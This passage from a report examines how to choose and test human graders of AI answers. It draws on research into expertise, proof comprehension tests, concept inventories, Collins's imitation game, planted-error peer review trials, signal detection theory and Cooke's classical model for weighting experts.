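A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes ignored the answers and chose at random, and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one. Other people's ratings dilute random choices, but deliberate sabotage pushes the average in the wrong direction. A degree check would not prevent either, because a grader who knows the subject can still do both.

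### What papers mean by "expert"

Researchers often report only that "experts" graded the answers, but the word covers very different people. Ma and colleagues used it for graders with experience of mathematics competitions, while in the study of the Hannover drug information centre even the "beginner" was a qualified doctor.

In *Deep Academic Survey*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that writes survey articles, which summarise the research on a topic. Of the 30 topics they used, 21 were in computer science and nine were in other fields, including battery materials. The main text reports the preferences of three "domain experts". According to an appendix, these were two senior doctoral researchers and a research scientist, all with experience in AI research. The team did not recruit a specialist for each topic outside computer science or ask the three to verify every technical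 claim.

The three graders agreed about as consistently outside their field as within it. When they compared the system's articles with those of a simple rival, all three preferred the same article on 20 of the 21 computer science topics and on all nine of the others. This would make sense if they mainly judged organisation and presentation, which an outsider can often do well. The system's articles also had an obvious visual advantage. An AI judge gave them an average of 5 out of 5 for their use of visual material, compared with 1.37 for the rival's.

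The ranking is therefore reasonable evidence about which articles read better as surveys, but weak evidence about whether their claims about batteries are true. Xu and colleagues themselves write that subject specialists must check the technical claims before anyone submits such an article. They are unusually clear about what their experts did. Papers that mention only "domain experts" could have used the same arrangement, so authors should report how many of the answers fell within each grader's field and what the graders checked.

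### Reputation and accuracy in six workshops

A recruiter choosing among graders from the right field would naturally pick the one with the longest experience or the best reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether such people are more accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 professionals in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, from relative novices to people with decades of experience.

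Participants first briefly described their training and careers to one another. Each then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well everyone, including themselves, would do on test questions about the workshop's topic. A person's status was the average rating they received from the others.

Participants then answered five to ten questions whose numerical answers the researchers knew from sources such as unpublished experimental results. For each question, they gave a best guess with a range around it, saw and discussed one another's estimates, and answered again in private. In two workshops, half the participants saw the estimates but did not discuss them. The researchers measured accuracy by how far each person's best guesses were from the correct answers.

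In the table, a positive correlation with accuracy means that people with higher status came closer to the truth.

| Workshop | People | Status and years of experience | Status and accuracy, first answers | Status and accuracy, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.51 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
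| Public health and medicine | 25 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

More experienced people tended to have higher status in every workshop. People's ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them (correlation 0.85), so asking candidates to rate their own expertise would have added little. But none of the 12 correlations between status and accuracy was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate people is to test them.

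The practical advice is good, but the figures don't show that status is useless for predicting accuracy. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected in each workshop. Nine of the 12 correlations are positive. Pooling the workshops, with more weight for the larger ones, gives correlations of about 0.19 for the first answers and 0.18 for the final ones, both just short of significance. Five to ten questions are also too few to measure anyone's accuracy precisely, which makes any real relationship look weaker.

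If the 0.19 figure is right, the higher-status person in a randomly chosen pair will be more accurate about 56% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

A panel would have gained more from combining people's judgments. Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops, and in five of them the final group average was about as good as the best-regarded person's answers, or better.

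In a later study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. It also found no clear difference in accuracy by title, affiliation or age. Participants who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. This is a small point in favour of credentials, because a calibrated grader is more likely to know when to ask for a second opinion.

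Experience may be such a weak guide partly because not all experience improves judgement. Burgman and colleagues point out that weather forecasters improve with practice because they find out within days whether they were right. Graders of AI answers usually don't find out whether their verdicts were correct.

### Experience and finding errors

Studies of people looking for mistakes may be more relevant to grading than studies of people estimating numbers. In *Don’t overthink it*, participants searched for errors in diagrams of business processes. High-performing experts found errors no more often than low-performing ones, but they were better at recognising diagrams that had none. When they were wrong, they were also more likely to have said that there was no error. For a grading panel, this would mean rejecting fewer correct answers but accepting no fewer wrong ones.

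In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, 47 people judged whether images of bumblebees from field guides matched. People with more years of experience answered "don't know" more often (a correlation of 0.54). They gave fewer wrong answers but also seemed to give fewer right ones. The sample included few experts, and extreme scores may have influenced the result.

If graders behave the same way, their experience helps a project only when they can decline a question and someone else can take it. The rule for Gemini's raters left them little freedom to decline.

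### What credentials are still good for

The people in the Australian workshops already worked in relevant fields, so their results are weak evidence on whether credentials separate professionals from outsiders. Other evidence on that question is much more favourable to credentials. On GPQA's science questions, specialists did far better than skilled people from other fields. Both groups had doctorates or were studying for them, so the subject of the degree mattered far more than its level, and a recruiter who recorded only "PhD" would have treated the two groups as equals.

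Knowing the subject probably helps most when the evidence conflicts. *Expertise in performance assessment*, a study based on assessors' own accounts, suggests that assessors who know little about the field struggle to combine such evidence. It gives the example of a medical student running a busy clinic, where the assessor has to decide whether to focus on the student's efficiency or their empathy towards patients. A grader faces a similar choice when an AI answer gives the right treatment but explains it badly.

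Credentials are also quick to check, which matters to a company with tens of thousands of contractors. A university or licensing body can confirm a qualification in minutes, whereas a good test requires a set of answers that experts have already verified. Credentials such as medical registration are harder to fake with AI than an online qualification task, which a chatbot can complete for the applicant. The company still has to supervise the work, because a credential doesn't show that the person who holds it is the one grading.

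Courts have long relied on credentials in a similar way. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined the reports and testimony of 11 experts in an Australian case and found information about proven ability for only three, all of whom mentioned examinations or regular proficiency tests. One of the three, a specialist in bloodstain patterns, classified stains live on the witness stand and then conceded that some earlier classifications in the case had been wrong, so even an expert who has passed an examination can make mistakes in a particular case.

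Recruiters can therefore sensibly use credentials in the right subject to decide who takes a test on answers of known quality, then choose graders by their results. They may worry that senior people will refuse to be tested. In the six workshops, only one of 124 participants did not allow the researchers to use their estimates, though no participant stood to lose a job over the results.

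## How can a grader's understanding of a subject be measured?

A trial on verified answers tests graders only on the mistakes in those answers. Graders who understand the subject should be more likely to catch unfamiliar mistakes, so it is useful to measure understanding separately. Teachers, psychologists and sociologists have developed several ways to do this. The main difficulty is that a well-read person can often repeat what an expert would say without understanding it.

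### Proof comprehension tests

Lecturers often test whether students understand a proof by asking them to reproduce it, but students can do that from memory without understanding it. In 2012 Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and colleagues published a model for writing better questions. It covers seven aspects of a proof, three about individual lines and four about the proof as a whole.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to show all seven. Suppose that a finite list contains every prime. Let N be 1 more than the product of the primes on the list. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so some prime q divides N. But dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so q is not on the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list contains every prime.

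| Aspect | Sample question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What does "q divides N" mean? | N is q times a whole number |
| Logical status of a statement | Does the proof establish that the list contains every prime? | No, it assumes this in order to contradict it |
| Justification | Why can't q be on the list? | Each prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1 |
| Summary | What is the main idea? | Any finite list of primes lets us build a number whose prime factors are all missing from it |
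| Structure | What are the main parts? | Building N, finding a prime factor, and showing that it is new |
| Examples | If the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, is N prime? | No, N is 30,031, which is 59 × 509 |
| Applying the method elsewhere | How would you show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4? | Multiply all such primes together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. The result must have a new prime factor of this kind |

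A source reader could answer the first three questions from the text and a dictionary. The last two are harder, but this proof is famous enough that someone who has read a number theory textbook may remember the answers. Examiners should therefore use an unfamiliar proof or ask where the method stops working.

For example, a grader could be asked whether the argument also shows that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The obvious attempt is to multiply such primes together, multiply by 4 and add 1. Starting with just the prime 5, this gives 21, whose prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave a remainder of 3. The statement is true, but this argument doesn't prove it. An AI answer could easily claim that "the same argument" works, so this question also resembles what graders have to do.

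### Evidence that comprehension tests work

Test writers need to check that their questions measure understanding. The grants database Grantome describes a project that developed tests for three proofs in an introductory proof course. The researchers first asked a small sample of mathematics students open-ended questions in interviews, then used the responses to develop the tests further. Interviews like these let test writers base wrong options on mistakes that students really make.

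*Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a lecturer's blog post, reports a mean score of about 75% on multiple-choice questions written with the 2012 model for a third-year analysis course. The lecturer says students found the questions quite hard. If each question had four options and students guessed whenever they didn't know, a score of 75% would mean they knew about two-thirds of the answers.

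In a 2014 experiment, Mark Hodds, Lara Alcock and Matthew Inglis trained students to explain each line of a proof to themselves. These students did better on a comprehension test, as we would expect if the test measures understanding. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) used tests based on the 2012 model to study proofs laid out to make their structure clearer, but could not show that this layout helped. Either the layout doesn't help or the tests couldn't detect the benefit.

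Researchers also disagree about whether the seven aspects are separate abilities. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, had people summarise a proof that they could consult as they wrote. Judges then compared the summaries in pairs to produce a ranking. Davies argues that comprehension of early undergraduate proofs is a single ability. If so, a panel could replace a long test with one summary. Expert judges have tended to favour summaries that mention a proof's logical structure and how it reaches its contradiction.

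Marking a test of understanding can take little work. Bickerton and Sangwin (2020), in *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof*, give a checklist for turning a proof into questions that a computer can mark. They also use proofs with some steps left blank for the student to fill in. But a blank for the remainder when N is divided by 5 tests only one line of the proof, and a panel would need new questions for every proof.

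Understanding a correct proof is also different from noticing that a proof is wrong. In *Assessing ITP Students' Validating Ability*, Fagan (2019) used a list of common faults to develop a separate multiple-choice test of whether students in introductory proof courses can judge a proof's validity. Giving the same people both kinds of test would show how closely the two abilities are related.

### Concept inventories

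In introductory physics, the best-known test of understanding is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. The current version has 30 multiple-choice questions that require almost no calculation. The wrong options match beliefs that students commonly hold, so a wrong answer also suggests what the student misunderstands.

One question concerns a collision between a heavy truck and a small car. Many students choose the option in which the truck exerts the greater force, although the two forces are equal by Newton's third law, which many of these students can recite. Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, recalled a student asking whether to answer the inventory according to what Mazur had taught or how the student really thought about these things.

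In a 1998 analysis of 62 courses with 6,542 students, Richard Hake compared scores before and after teaching, mostly on this inventory. Students in traditional courses made about 23% of the possible improvement, while those in courses with regular discussion of problems and immediate feedback made about 48%. Attending lectures and reading a textbook did little to raise scores, which is some evidence that the inventory measures more than exposure to the material. But it's unclear whether it measures a single thing. Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller found in 1995 that students' answers did not group together as the inventory's list of concepts would predict.

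The inventory doesn't ask for reasons. Two-tier tests, which David Treagust developed for science teaching in the 1980s, follow each question with a second one about the reason for the answer. An examiner could do this with the collision:

| Reason for saying the forces are equal | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Two objects always push on each other equally hard | The student understands the law |
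| The car's higher speed makes up for its smaller mass | The student thinks the forces would differ at other speeds |
| The vehicles stick together after the crash | The student thinks the forces depend on the outcome |

All three students would get the first question right, but only one has a correct reason. The second question also makes guessing less useful. With four options in each part, a guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right.

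A well-read person could still pass by recognising the standard correct reason. The inventory has also been in use for decades, so its questions and answers are easy to find. Colin West reported in 2023 that GPT-4's answers on it came close to expert level. Most inventories cover introductory courses, so they can show that a grader lacks the basics but give little evidence of whether someone can grade research-level answers.

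### Sorting problems

In a 1981 study, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight experts and eight novices to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems into groups by how they would solve them, without having to solve any. The experts were advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics.

Novices and experts made about the same number of groups. Novices tended to group problems that mentioned the same objects, such as springs or ramps, while experts tended to group problems that used the same physical principle, such as conservation of energy. The experts also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices, so speed would have been a misleading sign of expertise.

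A small version might use these problems:

- A block slides down a smooth ramp. How fast is it moving at the bottom?
- A compressed spring fires a ball straight up. How high does it rise?
- A rope holds a block still on a smooth ramp. How hard does the rope pull?

A novice would probably pair the two ramp problems. A physicist would more likely pair the sliding-block problem with the ball problem, because conservation of energy solves both quickly. But the physicist could also solve the sliding-block problem with forces and pair it with the rope problem, so the examiner should ask for the reason behind each grouping.

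The same idea works in other fields. Suppose three patients might receive the guideline drug from the invented creatinine case: the woman with high creatinine, and two men with normal levels, one frail and 88, the other healthy and 30. A source reader would probably group the two men together. A doctor might group the woman with the older man, because a person with little muscle makes little creatinine and can have weak kidneys despite a normal reading.

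Skill at sorting problems seems to be related to skill at solving them. Pamela Hardiman, Robert Dufresne and Jose Mestre found in 1989 that novices who relied more on principles sorted problems more like experts and also scored higher on problem-solving. That doesn't show that they would be better at finding mistakes in someone else's solution. Someone who has read about Chi's study will look for principles, and can get the names of the groups from textbook chapter headings. But they still have to recognise which principle applies to a new problem, which is harder to learn from headings.

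### The imitation game

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, tried a different test on himself. A physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered by email. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's, and tried to identify the real physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that seven couldn't tell and two took Collins for the physicist. Nature reported the result in 2006.

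None of the nine specialists identified the physicist, but nine is a small sample. Even if each had a 28% chance of doing so, there would be about a 5% chance that all nine would fail. All nine also read the same answers by one physicist, so the result depends partly on how well that person wrote.

The test needs a comparison group of people who should fail it. *Experiments with interactional expertise* describes trials in which judges could not tell people immersed in a group's language from full members of the group, but could identify people who were not immersed in it. In trials about blindness, sighted people were worse at passing as blind than blind people were at passing as sighted, presumably because blind people spend their lives talking with the sighted. Collins and Evans say they began these trials in 2007 expecting to find the point at which fluency gained through talk alone fails,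 and were surprised not to find it.

Larger trials began in 2011, and researchers have since used the method to study gender, religion, national identity and how well health workers understand their patients. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe crossing a road, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. The 221 judges read or listened to one description at a time and decided whether it was genuine, which is closer to grading than choosing between two answers is.

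Arsal and colleagues' statistical estimates imply the following accuracy for judges with no general tendency to say "genuine" or "fake".

| Judges | Genuine blind people or sighted pretenders | Genuine sighted people or blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 68% | 55% |
| 39 sighted specialists who train blind people to get around | 63% | 58% |
| 136 sighted people with little contact with blind people | 59% | 63% |

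Judges who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Judges did best when they belonged to the group whose experience the pretenders were imitating. At spotting sighted pretenders, the specialists scored lower than the blind judges but higher than the other sighted judges, as we would expect if working closely with blind people helps. Judges tended to accept descriptions as genuine, and a grader with the same tendency would accept more wrong answers.

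Judges could also have done fairly well without knowing anything about blindness, by trusting the longer descriptions. Those by blind people averaged 338 words, while those by sighted pretenders averaged 184. A panel that uses this test should keep the answers to a similar length.

### Specialists and outsiders mark the same answers

Collins repeated the gravitational-wave test in 2015, after a period of spending less time with the physicists. This time nine people answered eight new questions. Markers scored all 72 answers, in random order, from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), for a maximum of 32 points per person.

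One question asked how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if its mirrors could withstand ten times the laser power. More power should improve sensitivity at high frequencies by reducing the noise from the random arrival of photons, which matters most there. But it may worsen sensitivity at low frequencies, because it also makes the light push on the mirrors less steadily, and that matters most at low frequencies. A well-read person might miss this and say that more light means a better signal.

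The table gives the average score for each group.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
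| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The highest-scoring astronomer or astrophysicist told Collins that their answers drew on seminars, papers they had read while serving on review committees, and articles at the level of Scientific American. This is roughly the background of a good source reader. When specialists marked the answers, the astronomers and astrophysicists scored far below Collins and the gravitational-wave physicists.

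The table also shows how different people mark the same answers. The specialists put their fellow specialists 8 points ahead of the astronomers and astrophysicists. The social scientists who knew Collins's work put the specialists 4 points ahead, and the other social scientists only 2. Collins, who could not do the calculations, put them 10 points ahead.

He later asked two physicists from other fields to mark the answers. One put the specialists 7 points ahead, and the other only 1. The Physics World reviewer would choose such physicists as referees over someone like Collins. Neither separated the specialists from the others as clearly as Collins did, but two people are too few to settle the question.

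Collins also wrongly marked down the physicists' answers to one question because his knowledge was out of date. The question asked what kinds of noise a detector avoids by being underground and very cold. Collins thought the main reason for going underground was to escape changes in gravity caused by moving air. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. A grader who passes a test of understanding may therefore need to take a new one after a few years, especially in a field that moves quickly.

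Collins writes that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as producing one. His results fit this idea, but they come from very few people. They also show only whether markers could tell specialists from others, which is different from telling right answers from wrong ones because specialists can be wrong.

### Understanding or fluent talk

UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that Collins had "fooled" the judges. He denies that the first test was a hoax and describes it as a demonstration of genuine understanding. The disagreement is partly about what understanding means. Collins and Evans define it here as something people show in conversation or by answering questions, which is different from being able to do the work, and by that definition passing the test counts as understanding.

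The Physics World reviewer objects that the rules ban mathematical questions, because such questions would immediately reveal the sociologist. Collins and Evans reply that physicists don't do mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers either. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work.

Collins and Evans say their conjecture about fluency is hard to test because someone who fails may not have had enough conversation, and someone who passes may have gained some of their fluency from practice.

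For graders, the objection about mathematics matters more than the definition. A panel that grades derivations should add questions that require calculation, even though such questions would break the rules of the original game.

A related test suits fields where experts belong to opposing schools. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which a person must state an opposing position so well that its supporters can't tell the person from one of their own. Times Higher Education's *The imitation game* gives a similar example from Collins and Evans's research, on whether atheists can pretend to be Christians.

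In statistics, an examiner could ask a Bayesian to explain why a frequentist won't assign a probability to a hypothesis, then have frequentists judge the explanation. A grader who can't explain this may treat a defensible answer from the other school as a mistake. But someone who has read a few essays by frequentists could probably pass without being able to analyse data. The test also doesn't show which side is right.

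### Explaining the work aloud

AI has created a similar problem for academic conferences, because people can now submit proofs they don't understand. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, therefore requires a video with every submission to its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the main aim is to make sure authors understand their result and can present it properly.

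According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper's video should last 20 to 30 minutes. At least one author must appear in it and explain the problem, why it matters, the main ideas of the proof and how the authors overcame the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but an author must give it. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

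A recorded talk is a weak test of understanding, because an author can read out a script that an AI system wrote. STOC worries that authors won't be able to answer basic questions about their papers, but a recording doesn't let anyone ask such questions. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand much less. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, yet they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, which could penalise people who know the subject well but speak badly. The conference describes its new policies as experiments, and it is too early to know whether the videos reveal authors who don't understand their papers.

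The 2026 statement on hiring by a group of theory faculty, quoted in *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), comes closer to a real examination. It advises hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test how thoroughly the candidate understands them. They could do this with a "chalk talk" at a blackboard or more mathematical interviews. Limiting the number of papers gives the committee time for detailed questions.

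Follow-up questions make a live explanation informative, because someone who has memorised a proof may explain it perfectly but get stuck at the first change to it. After someone has presented Euclid's proof, the examiner can ask what would happen without the added 1. The product's prime factors would then all be on the original list, so the contradiction would disappear. The examiner can keep changing the proof until the person has to work something out.

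Rozenblit and Keil found that explaining something step by step makes people less overconfident, so an oral examination may help graders see which questions they should decline. However, examiners can mistake confidence for knowledge, so two examiners should ask the same opening questions and mark the answers separately before discussing them.

Fortnow suggests that AI could interview candidates about their research but expects computer science departments to feel uneasy about this. An AI interviewer could question every candidate for a grading job about the subject for much less than a specialist would charge. The company would first have to check that the AI's questions and marks were good enough. Candidates interviewed at home could also get their answers from another AI system.

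### Cost, AI help and prediction

The costs below are rough, because they depend on the subject and on whether someone has already written a suitable test.

| Test | Cost | Resistance to AI help | Evidence that it predicts good grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof comprehension test | Hours of expert time for each proof, then cheap | Low unless supervised | None |
| Concept inventory | Years to develop, almost nothing to use | Low unless supervised | None |
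| Sorting task | An expert has to choose the problems, then about 15 minutes per person | Low unless supervised | None |
| Imitation game | Several specialists have to read each person's answers | Low by email, higher in a supervised room | Indirect, from Collins's small test |
| Recorded explanation | About half an hour to watch each one | Low, because AI can write the script | None |
| Live explanation with questions | One or two experts for about half an hour per person | High in person, lower by video call | None |

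STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027. Watching one 20- to 30-minute video for each would take roughly 555 to 830 hours, or about 6 to 8 hours for each of the 99 committee members. Examining a panel of 30 graders for half an hour each, with two examiners per grader, would take only about 30 hours of expert time.

AI help has changed which tests are worth using. When Collins answered his seven questions by email, the judges could reasonably assume that he had written the answers himself. A candidate today could paste in a chatbot's answers, so any written test taken at home mainly measures whether the candidate is honest. A cheap written test is still useful in a supervised room without devices, and a panel could use one to screen candidates and keep the experts' time for questioning those who pass.

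The biggest gap, shown in the last column, is that none of these studies measured people's understanding and then checked how accurately the same people graded AI answers. Better understanding plausibly leads to better grading, but we don't know how strong the relationship is or which of the tests best predicts grading accuracy.

Grading accuracy can't be a perfect measure of a grader's understanding, because grading also takes time and care. The programming students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could write code but still marked many wrong programs as correct. They might well have done better on a programming exam than their grading suggests.

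A study to fill the gap would need about 85 graders, more than most grading panels have, for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and grading accuracy. Each grader would also have to grade many answers, because imprecise scores make a correlation look weaker than it is. If the true correlation were 0.6, but the test had a reliability of 0.8 and the grading scores only 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.38. The study should include source readers as well as subject experts, since a test that works only among experts wouldn't help a panel distinguish them from source readers.

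## How can a panel test its graders on answers whose quality is known?

Tests of understanding take up experts' time, and nobody has shown that they predict good grading. A panel can also test grading directly by giving its graders answers it already knows are right or wrong. Medical journals have tested their reviewers this way since the 1990s, using papers with planted mistakes.

### Planted errors in journal papers

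In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (Godlee, 1998), researchers took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. If all the reviewers had been equally good, with an average chance of 25% of finding each weakness, at most about 10% would have found none, so some were probably much worse than others.

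Some reviewers did not know who had written the paper, some had to sign their reports, and one group did not know they were in a study. None of these conditions significantly changed how many weaknesses they found. But reviewers who knew who had written the paper were more likely to recommend rejection, so a reviewer can become stricter without finding more errors.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training improves peer review. They recruited 609 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-study package, and the third had no training.

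| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 (of 9) | Recommended rejecting paper 2 | Major errors found in paper 3, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-study package | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error out of nine. By the third paper the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for scores on the first paper and for multiple comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained ones 2.7, apparently on that third paper, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.20 to 0.90. A small benefit may therefore have lasted, although Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

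Reviewers may have noticed more than they reported, because some probably stopped looking once they had enough reasons to reject a paper. But those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it on average than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the averages for later papers may be too high.

A paper with nine errors is also easier to recognize as flawed than an AI answer with one. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. Someone with a 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, would find at least one of the nine about 95% of the time, but would miss a single error 71% of the time. A panel should plant only one error in each test answer, because a single mistake, such as the borrowed minus sign in the physics audit, can make an AI answer wrong.

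Reviewers can also reject a bad paper without noticing its most serious flaw. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flawed method of assigning patients to treatments. Even among reviewers who rejected the papers, just over 60% identified it.

For a grading panel, the main weakness of these experiments is that every test paper deserved rejection, so a reviewer who rejected them all unread would have made the right recommendation every time. The trained reviewers found more errors but also rejected more papers, and because the test included no sound papers, we can't tell how many of those they would have rejected.

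### Separating ability from strictness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar research in the 1950s, is a standard way to measure how well a grader distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, separately from how readily the grader rejects answers. It assumes that each answer arouses some degree of suspicion in the grader. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but some right answers arouse more than some wrong ones. The grader rejects an answer when suspicion exceeds a personal threshold, which is lower for a strict grader.

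The grader's ability is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong answers and the average for right ones, measured in standard deviations. It is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong answers flagged) − z(share of right answers flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%.

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
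|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 40% | 80% |
| Right answers flagged | 5% | 20% |
| z for wrong answers | −0.25 | 0.84 |
| z for right answers | −1.64 | −0.84 |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.68 |

The strict grader is somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but much of the difference between catching 40% and 80% of wrong answers comes from strictness. If the lenient grader lowered their threshold for flagging answers until they too flagged 20% of right answers, they would catch about 71% of the wrong ones.

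A panel that compares the two graders by accuracy could choose the less able one. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the lenient grader's verdicts are 89.5% accurate and the strict grader's are 80% accurate. If half are wrong, the lenient grader's accuracy drops to 67.5% and the strict grader's stays at 80%.

Strictness is probably also easier to change than ability. In the BMJ trial, 91% of the self-study group still recommended rejecting the third paper, compared with 74% of the untrained group, although it was no longer clear that the self-study group found more errors. A panel with a lenient but able grader could therefore start by explaining how much harm a false acceptance can do.

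The calculation assumes that a grader's suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, which may not be true. It also fails when a grader flags none or all of the answers in a group, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the group's total.

### Weighting graders by their results

A panel can also use test results to decide how much each member's opinion counts. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for questions such as how likely a reactor part is to fail. Experts answer the real questions along with calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert usually gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

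Two scores determine each expert's weight, as Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The calibration score shows whether the true values fall where the expert's estimates imply they should. Suppose that on ten calibration questions, all the true values fall within one expert's ranges, five above the middle estimates and five below. An expert whose ranges have the right coverage would do this badly or worse about 55% of the time, so the score is 0.55. If six of the ten values fall outside another expert's ranges, three on each side, that expert's score is only about 0.002.

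The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, and experts with very poor calibration usually get no weight.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance generally gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. Cooke was assessing his own method, but the advantage also appeared when researchers set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 applications.

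The method assumes that experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the real ones. For graders, this means the test answers must contain the same kinds of mistakes as the real answers they will grade.

Graders give verdicts instead of ranges, so a panel would need different weights. In the earlier example of a hundred answers, the experts were 92% accurate and the source readers 84%. If the panel weighted graders by overall accuracy, two readers would still outvote an expert, because the standard formula for independent graders, log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), gives an expert a weight of 2.4 and each reader 1.7.

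Weights that use both error rates work better. An expert in that example rejects 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, so a rejection is 16 times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one. A reader passes all the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so a pass is only 1.25 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. Before anyone grades an answer, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is right. If an expert rejects it, the odds become 4 to 1 that it is wrong. If two readers also pass it, and their grades are treated as independent, those odds fall only to about 2.6 to 1, so the panel should reject the answer.

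### Judging graders without known answers

Answers of known quality are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to assess graders without them. The simplest is the hidden repeat, in which the panel gives a grader the same answer again some weeks later, without saying so, and checks whether the verdict changes. If a grader reverses 10% of their right-or-wrong verdicts, one verdict in each reversed pair must be wrong, so at least 5% of their verdicts on the repeated answers are wrong. The error rate could be much higher, because this check misses any mistake the grader makes both times.

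Haldar and Hockenmaier found that making AI judges consistent did not make them more accurate. Three AI models judged whether summaries matched the articles they summarised. With random variation turned off, each model should always give the same verdict on the same summary, but its accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than the average single run with variation. Taking the majority verdict of three varied runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Grading a difficult answer twice may similarly help people, provided they don't just remember their first verdict.

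The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau noticed that people can be consistent simply by giving everything the same score. Their index therefore also requires a grader to distinguish between answers:

index = variance between scores for different answers / variance between repeated scores for the same answer

A grader whose scores have a variance of 6 between answers and 0.5 between repeats has an index of 6/0.5 = 12. The index is based on the assumption that good judges make fine distinctions consistently. They do, but so does a grader who gives one point per hundred words. Answers of 300, 600 and 900 words would get 3, 6 and 9 points every time, so the index would be infinite.

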